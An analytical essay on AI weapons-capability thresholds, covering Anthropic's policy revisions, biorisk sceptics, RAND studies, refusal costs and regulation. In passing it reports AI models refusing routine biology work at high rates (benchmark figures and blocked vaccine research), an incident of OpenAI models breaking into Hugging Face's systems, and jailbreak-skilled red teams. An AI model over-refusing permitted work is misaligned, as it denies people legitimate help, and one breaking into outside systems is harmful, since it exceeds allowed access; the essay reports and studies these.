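The current policy sets no margin for weapons. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has on a chosen date, and it analyses a new public model separately if that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The 2023 policy was meant to give notice before a dangerous model was built. Outsiders now get an account of models Anthropic has already built, along with its plans for monitoring what comes next.

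### The new definition of the novel-weapons threshold

Critics also worry that a company may redefine a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic has defined the novel-weapons threshold in three ways since March 2025, and it replaced the definition in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) after three months.

| In force from | Who gets the help | What the model does for them | Scale of damage |
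|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons, for example by speeding up existing work | Not specified |
| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly helps them make or obtain weapons and use them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | Well-resourced teams, such as those with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Substitutes for a scarce, world-leading specialist, from design through to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

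In the May revision, Anthropic lowered the amount of damage a weapon must be able to cause to fall under the threshold, but raised the ability a model must have. A model that made an expert team much faster could have met the earlier definitions if the weapon was destructive enough. Under the new definition, the model must be able to stand in for a leading specialist.

Anthropic said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new definition is more specific. Asking whether a model can replace a particular kind of specialist gives experts something definite to compare, while they could argue indefinitely about whether its help is "significant". The definition also fits a plausible theory of the danger, in which money and ordinary scientific training are fairly easy to find but a lack of the rarest expertise holds a programme back.

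In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the revision, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believed its earlier arguments for why models fell short of the threshold would also hold under the new definition. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and applied its old arguments without repeating the analysis. Outside reviewers or regulators might disagree with it.

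Anthropic's assurance does not settle whether the threshold rose. Any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one, so past findings of "not crossed" would stand whether Anthropic had raised the threshold or only clarified it. A model that crossed the old threshold but not the new one would be more informative. Mythos 5 comes close, because Anthropic says that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced actors, which closely resembles the ability described in February. But the February definition also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic does not say in its summary of findings whether the help extends that far, so Mythos 5 may not have met either definition.

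On balance, the new wording makes the threshold clearer and requires a more capable model to cross it. It also makes the burden of proof more unequal. Under the February definition, a model could cross the threshold by helping significantly with making and using a weapon. Evaluators must now judge whether a team could complete every stage with the model in place of a leading specialist, and doubt about any one stage is enough for the threshold to count as not crossed.

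### Earlier alarms and harder tests

One proposed remedy is to add warning levels below the novel-weapons threshold. Companies would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and define the new levels by how much a model helps with particular steps that now stop most people. For example, a company could commit in advance to stronger safeguards if a model cut the time people needed for a difficult task by a stated amount, or if experts had to correct its work less often than a stated rate. It could set separate levels for knowledge and for practical execution. A model could then trigger a response before it reached the novel-weapons threshold, and a company that wanted to do nothing would have to explain why.

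Companies already use similar early thresholds elsewhere. Google DeepMind has alert thresholds, and Anthropic's 2025 policy included a checkpoint for AI research, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test for the more serious thresholds. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with milder safeguards attached, might be sensible, but it does not suggest the same for weapons.

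More alarms would mean more false ones, and legitimate researchers would face much of the disruption. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If a company can over-block this much at its existing thresholds, it would probably do so more often if it added several lower ones. The company would also have to choose the right bottlenecks. An attacker may find a way around the one it measures, and publishing a detailed list would show attackers which problems to solve first.

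Measuring bottlenecks takes people as well as computers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic's finding on that model relied heavily on human-intensive evaluations. If warning levels depend on such evaluations, a company could not recheck them for every small update and would need less labor-intensive tests to decide when to repeat the full evaluations.

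Another proposal, from 2024, is to build tests so demanding that a pass would persuade even sceptics that a model is dangerous. One such test would be a randomised trial in which people without expertise attempt a complete but relatively harmless laboratory project that stands in for a dangerous one. Half would have help from an AI model and half would have only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, access to a secure laboratory and perhaps three months, with a large reward for success. Experts could supervise the work, and a vetted team working with law enforcement could handle the most sensitive parts separately. Supporters argue that companies and governments should agree on such a test in advance, because a government is unlikely to impose expensive restrictions based on a knowledge quiz.

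With a hundred participants, the trial would cost $5 million in grants alone, and the result might still be unclear. If five of the fifty people with the model succeeded and none of the fifty without it did, the difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If both groups did well, the result would be alarming, but it would not show that the model had made much difference. The trial would also provide little evidence about novel weapons, where the people of concern are already skilled.

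Time is a more serious obstacle. Three months of laboratory work, plus recruitment and analysis, could take longer than the tested model remains the best available. A company could assume that newer models are at least as capable, so a positive result would remain useful, but a negative one would soon be out of date. The people running the trial would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a positive result, and supporters of such a trial leave open whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

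## The view that thresholds overstate the danger

Other critics think companies raise the alarm too easily. They doubt that a model that explains biology well brings anyone much closer to a weapon, because a lack of information seldom stops people. On this view, a company that tightens its safeguards after a model does well on biology tests is responding to the removal of only a minor obstacle.

These sceptics include scholars of weapons programmes as well as AI researchers. The biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that analysts overrate written knowledge and underrate practical skill and organisation. Peppin and colleagues, including Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an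 attack compared with the internet alone. They pointed out that an attack harms people only after someone has made and released something physical, and that research had not yet shown how better information raises the risk across that whole process.

### What stops people

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of experiments. Someone following a model's instructions would have the same trouble, and without training would not notice when the instructions were wrong. Turning a biological agent into a weapon also takes several further stages.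 Each stage needs different skills, and a group has to fit the stages together while avoiding detection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes most assessments of new technology for looking only at the first stage.

The Soviet plant was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, which a small group might not need to do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a closer comparison. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay based partly on interviews with biosecurity experts, reports that the cult had about $1 billion and a team of doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was a deadly biological agent from a rooftop and harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several steps.

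Yet the same cult made a nerve agent and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Olvera gives one reason why mistakes may matter less in chemistry. A trace of contamination rarely matters in a chemical, but stray microbes multiply and can ruin a culture within hours. The sceptics' case therefore applies mainly to biology, while the companies' thresholds also cover chemical weapons.

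Few people want to carry out such an attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, but a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over half a century contains only 36 with a biological weapon, and their median death toll was zero. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the biosecurity researcher David Manheim said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues instead that if the few people with the motive have so far lacked the skill, a model that supplies it removes the main protection. The historical record is consistent with both views because it does not show how many people wanted to carry out an attack but gave up.

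### Skill that can be put into words

Much of the argument depends on tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but do not write down. Some of it can be put into words. An experienced virologist can look at a failed experiment and say what probably went wrong, even if no textbook covers the case. The rest is bodily, or "somatic", such as how gently to handle a fragile sample, which biologists learn through repetition.

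A language model can supply practical knowledge that can be put into words. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test that SecureBio designed to measure practical knowledge. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience connecting them. A model can retain those facts without that experience. This undercuts the early sceptical claim that models only repeat what a search engine would find.

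Text cannot teach manual skill, and a written test cannot measure it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some know-how belongs to teams and disappears when they break up, so no individual could pass it on, let alone a model. Early laboratory evidence gives the sceptics some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found no significant difference between beginners with a model and those without one in how many completed a set of tasks.

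The two sides disagree about how much of the necessary skill is physical. Ho and Berg think sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill at least somewhat, because virologists who discuss these dangers do not treat it as clearly more important than other obstacles. A reader of Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA replied that ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry are enough for most of the procedures it describes, and that Aum Shinrikyo was freakishly incompetent. That is one anonymous opinion, but it identifies a real weakness in the argument, because the difficulty of the hardest techniques matters only if an attacker has to use them.

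Automation could make manual skill less important. OpenAI's o4-mini-high has already written scripts that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA correctly. Olvera reports that even the most skeptical experts she interviewed expected general-purpose robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer, although today's systems need expert calibration for each new task.

Sceptics also object that making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg found that companies' tests covered this obstacle marginally at best. But many people already work in such laboratories. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled postdoctoral researcher, than about beginners. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological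 weapons* describes cases in which the users were scientists. For these people, equipment and hands-on skill are much smaller barriers, and a model's troubleshooting advice may be more useful. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger against the known-weapons threshold, which concerns people with only basic training, than against the novel-weapons threshold.

### RAND's planning study

For a time the sceptics' best experimental evidence came from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play attackers planning a biological attack. Twelve main teams of three people were split evenly across four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each person could work up to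 80 hours over seven weeks.

Four biologists and four security experts graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied each plan's biological score by its operational score and took the square root, so that strength in one area could not fully make up for weakness in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. Its overall score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

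In RAND's study, biological attack plans from teams with a chatbot scored an average of 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and no plan reached the 7 needed to count as satisfactory. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point improvement would have left the average plan far from workable, so the study is good evidence that those chatbots did not make such plans viable. It is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that Walsh (2024) quoted from RAND's announcement, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

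Two other features of the study limit what it can show about thresholds. First, the chatbots had their safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Companies now test versions that almost never refuse. Second, the main teams had relevant research experience, so they were not the beginners that the known-weapons threshold describes. RAND added two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans scored lowest and third lowest of all fifteen, but it had no similar team without a chatbot for comparison. The highest score went to another extra team, skilled at getting past chatbots' restrictions. However, its members had relied mainly on published research, and their plan was not graded in the final round, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

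The three RAND researchers did not expect their result to last. They warned that they had not measured how far the chatbots were from being useful, and one of them, Christopher Mouton, said in a remark reported by DailyAI that future models might close the gap. Another, Ella Guest, has since helped to test much more capable systems. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that Guest co-wrote, found that seven AI agents could begin to operate specialised biological software, which "could lower expertise barriers". RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight agents on designing DNA, and all of them produced biologically coherent segments in at least some attempts. Neither report repeated the early study's comparison of people who had a model with people who did not, but both show that its chatbots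 are a poor guide to current models. Turning a digital design into a working protein remains the largest barrier, according to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026).

Other RAND authors reject the sceptics' reasoning altogether. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they judged that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. However, the Norwegian case involves chemistry, where the sceptics' argument is already weakest, and Brent and McKelvey assessed conversations with the models, not anyone's success in following the advice. Peppin and colleagues reached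 the opposite conclusion at about the same stage of AI development because they wanted evidence connecting information to real harm, whereas Brent and McKelvey considered accurate guidance for a motivated person dangerous enough.

### The cost of false alarms

If the sceptics are right, safeguards bring little benefit to offset their drawbacks, the most visible of which is blocked research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Even after loosening the controls in August, it did not consider the model usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic defends the initial block by citing the scale of the possible harm and arguing that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks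 or months.

Safeguards can also block the wrong requests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work, though safeguards may do better when the hazard is more obvious.

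Researchers outside major centres may lose the most. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes running into these restrictions after Nigeria's government called for work on a vaccine against Lassa fever. Companies offer vetted researchers fuller access, but an academic complained in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that such schemes could favour selected institutions. These individual complaints do not show how much research the safeguards have delayed.

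Sceptics also fear that repeated warnings will lose their force. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s analysts have claimed that one technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons, and that exaggerated fears after the attacks of September 2001 led to expensive programmes that did not work. The title of Mauroni's commentary, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, suggests how some defence analysts now receive such warnings. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* blames advocacy groups, saying that their incentives push them towards worst cases while most practitioners stay out of the public debate. But the absence of an attack does not prove that a warning was false, because a threshold describes what a model can do, and a dangerous model may go unused or its safeguards may work.

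Finally, on this view, thresholds draw attention away from more basic protections. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would bring "the most bang for our buck". One example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Screening works whether or not a customer has used AI, because it applies when someone tries to obtain the DNA itself. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had done significant work on evaluating AI models but had left practical steps to reduce the risk underdeveloped.

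That imbalance does not show that AI thresholds caused the neglect. Worry about AI has sometimes helped strengthen the other controls. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, although President Trump later rescinded it. AI companies probably would not have spent their classifier budgets on DNA screening. The objection applies more to governments and charities, which have to choose between funding AI safeguards and funding DNA screening.

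### Facts and tolerance for risk

Part of this dispute is factual. Trials could show how much a model helps beginners and trained people with laboratory work. It is much harder to find out how many people with access to a laboratory would use it to kill. Sceptics and their opponents can agree on all these facts and still disagree about safeguards.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting sound instructions, a 2% chance of having the skill to carry them out and a 10% chance of obtaining everything else without being caught. If these chances are independent, one attempt in a thousand succeeds (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1). A model that guarantees sound instructions doubles that to two in a thousand, and it would double the chance of success however hard the other steps were. The scarcity of skill and equipment therefore doesn't make the model's help proportionally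 small. The sceptics have to show either that attackers could already get the instructions or that the resulting risk is still low enough to accept.

If there were one serious attempt every ten years, this model would add one successful attack every 10,000 years on average. Even if that attack could kill a million people, reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept much inconvenience to prevent it, since it will probably never happen in their lifetimes. No laboratory trial can settle that disagreement. People also die when treatments are delayed, so even someone who cares only about the average number of deaths would need to know how much the safeguards slow research.

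## The view that thresholds do not bind the companies that set them

Critics argue that even an early and accurate warning is of little use if the company can change its promised response. They point out that the same company defines the threshold, decides whether a model has reached it and chooses the response. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company accountable.

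Companies need to revise these policies because they write them before they know what their models will be able to do, but critics object to revisions that relax a promise just as it becomes difficult to keep. In a small example from 2024, Anthropic doubled the time allowed between rounds of tests and disclosed at the same time that it had finished one round three days late. The extra time may well produce better tests, but a deadline does little to constrain a company that can extend it after missing it.

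### Changes before the release of Claude Opus 4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not specified the ASL-4 protections, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that day. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. But the 2023 promise also covered detailed tests to give early warning of those capabilities, which the 2025 policy did not include.

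Anthropic had withdrawn the promise seven weeks before the release. It explained in its change log that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the withdrawal at the end of the policy, but its web page summarising revisions mentioned only the new promise. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can retreat from it without public scrutiny. Anthropic answered that it follows a rigorous process and needs its board's approval.

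Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have continuing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covers theft by the employees best placed to steal a model, though it still covers theft by employees without such access.

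Anthropic considered jailbreaks the greater danger and said that so few employees could steal a model that they added little to the risk. That is a reasonable judgment about which is more likely, but a single thief who published the weights would let anyone run the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic could not patch those copies as it can patch a jailbreak.

Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy at the time and later led its 2026 rewrite, has said that people disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it was meant to stop even technical employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. The amendment settled a real confusion, but it did so in favour of the requirement that Anthropic could meet by the release date, when the earlier wording might have forced a delay.

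### The February 2026 rewrite

The 2025 policy set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from users or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the company met the security standard. Anthropic removed these provisions in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

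| Commitment | 2025 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A public commitment | Dropped; Anthropic recommends a similar standard to the whole industry |
| Withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training if ASL-3 protections are missing | Required if temporary measures fail; the pause applied to security | Dropped |
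| ASL-3 protections for known weapons | Required, but Anthropic could lower them if a rival was careless | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Stronger protections for novel weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow | ASL-3 or better over more kinds of use; security against stronger attackers only recommended |
| Notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Required | Dropped |
| Delay of development or release until risk is contained | Followed from the commitments above | Conditional on what competitors do |
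| Responsible Scaling Officer, confidential reporting by staff, yearly outside review of procedures | Required | Kept |

Anthropic's new promise on known weapons is firmer on paper than its old one. It now commits to ASL-3 even if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent protection, whereas it had previously reserved the right to lower its required safeguards in that case. Its commitments for more dangerous models are weaker than before. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, write that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might relax if rivals did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

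Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers the case that worries critics most, in which several companies have comparable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, but it does not commit to delaying while it does so.

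Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic judges whether a model is highly capable solely by how far it could automate or speed up AI research. A model could therefore cross the novel-weapons threshold without triggering either promise. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and under the current wording it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic always had that freedom, but it has given up the obligation to pause, so outsiders can no longer say in advance when it would have to stop.

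Instead of further safety levels, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals it calls "ambitious, yet achievable". One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. By April it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

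In a Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether it considers the risks of its models justified by their benefits. If it decides to proceed mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This could be a useful warning of a different kind, since Anthropic would be admitting that the industry as a whole had become dangerous, but it would still be releasing models.

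Outside scrutiny of the reports is limited. Anthropic has to commission an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. A dangerous ability in biology does not by itself trigger a review. A later revision, in April, strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Trust power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. In July, citing sensitive information and the company's growth, Anthropic stopped promising to show the completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. This weakened an internal check, because employees who see the unredacted reports can object if the public version hides too much.

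### What companies reserve the right to do if rivals are careless

Anthropic's earlier promises were always conditional. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. To trigger the exception, the второй version required only that a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, but it would still have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Because this clause was in a footnote, many people thought the promise to pause was absolute, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

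OpenAI included an equivalent clause in the announcement of its April 2025 framework. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. That month, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

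OpenAI's conditions usefully rule out a quiet change, but they require little protection. If a rival releases a model with no protection against weapons misuse, almost any safeguard is more protective. The test of overall risk may not help much either, because once attackers can use an unguarded model, an equally capable OpenAI model with slightly weaker safeguards may add little to the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the broader criticism that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

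Google DeepMind made a looser reservation, without a procedure like OpenAI's. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, it warned that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under the 2026 edition, it still considers rivals' models when deciding how strong its safeguards need to be. Three of the leading developers have therefore said publicly that their conduct could depend on what their competitors do. If one of them used its clause, the others would have a stronger case for using theirs.

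### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stopped while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

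The argument depends on how the other companies react. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of enabling a catastrophe with their next model, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the figure falls to 7.8%. But if its absence raises the chance for each of the other four to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. If all five developers accept this reasoning, none of them stops.

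Companies have a better case for not acting alone on weapons misuse than on some other dangers, because an attacker can choose the least guarded model. One company's safeguards protect few people if an equally capable model is available elsewhere without them. That is a reason for governments to set rules for all companies, and it is also why a company might see little point in halting its own work. It is a weaker reason for dropping safeguards that impose little burden, and Anthropic has not dropped them.

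Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the novel-weapons threshold could have required the company to stop or slow down alone. This would have hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, done little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but a company has a strong motive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so carries a severe penalty. A lighter penalty could therefore make companies' declarations more honest.

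This is a serious reply to the critics, and it exposes a conflict in how thresholds are designed. The more drastic the response a warning triggers, the more the warning matters, but also the more reason the company has not to give it. The conflict would ease if models were judged by people independent of the company, which stands to lose from a pause. Anthropic largely kept the judgement in-house and reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold.

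Karnofsky also believes that the protections the old policy implied for the next level were not achievable. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and in Karnofsky's view no company could secure its models against state-backed attackers that soon without nearly halting development. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the highest level of security is "currently not possible". The company could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy.

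Williams and Freund broadly accept the defence, though their first reaction to the rewrite was negative. They compare three options Anthropic had if it could not provide the required safeguards. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that a company will not follow.

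They think the change does some harm. The promise to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies release anyway would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency, and they note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They prefer honesty partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the old threshold was less binding than it looked, and the rewrite mainly exposed a weakness that already existed.

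In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals, which gives some reason to think that a company may stop alone. It had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and suspended a significant number of research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard.

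The threshold was only one cause of OpenAI's response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An actual break-in is more persuasive than a test result, and a company is unlikely to get comparable evidence about biological weapons before a disaster. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework as its models reached the highest level, so it was revising its response to the threshold while carrying it out.

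### What the law adds

Legislators have made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

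Neither state sets a capability threshold for weapons or gives a regulator the power to block a release. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but it leaves each company to decide which capabilities would make such an incident likely. California's only technical threshold is the amount of computing power used in training, which determines which developers have to comply. A company can still change how it plans to respond to a dangerous model, but it can no longer do so secretly.

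The legal duties may not cover every promise in the voluntary policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both meet their legal obligations through documents separate from those policies, and OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. Its strictest promise, to halt development at the Critical level, concerns models it has not yet released. A company might therefore abandon its most important commitments without breaking the law.

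Of these regimes, only the European Union's lets a regulator overrule a company's decision to release a model, and only in the European market. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice define their own levels of risk in terms of what models can do, and commit to proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. But under Article 93 of the AI Act, the law behind the Code, the European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

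Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give an American regulator similar power. None was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how the decision would work:

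- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so companies would have no fixed federal line to test against.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A company's own finding that the model was below a threshold would no longer be enough.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

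Dario Amodei made a related proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies would examine models, and the government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is consistent with Anthropic's statement in February that third parties should ideally decide whether companies' safety arguments are adequate. It also partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was pressing for regulation less vigorously than its own reasoning required.

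A regulator would face the same ambiguous tests as the companies, so the burden of proof would matter here too. Doubt would count against release if a company needed approval, but if officials had to prove a model was dangerous before blocking it, they would need the kind of proof that Anthropic could not produce for its own models.

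## What knowledge tests and expert judgement can show

A regulator with the power to block a release would still have to decide whether a model was dangerous, starting from much the same evidence that companies have now. Most of that evidence comes from question sets, longer tasks that a model carries out on a computer, and specialists who probe the model and give an opinion. Evaluators can collect all of it in the short time before a release, without laboratory work.

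### Questions, tasks and specialists

A question set is an exam that a computer marks. Ho and Berg point out that only these tests give scores that anyone can easily compare across companies and over time. In mid-2025, question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. High scores are much harder to interpret than low ones, which are reassuring because a model that lacks the basic knowledge can't teach it to anyone.

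Some tests are easier than the tasks they are meant to represent. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions that Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. Its main purpose is to help developers make models forget hazardous material. LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, is closer to laboratory work, but in one part the model has to find errors that the test's writers inserted into published instructions, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

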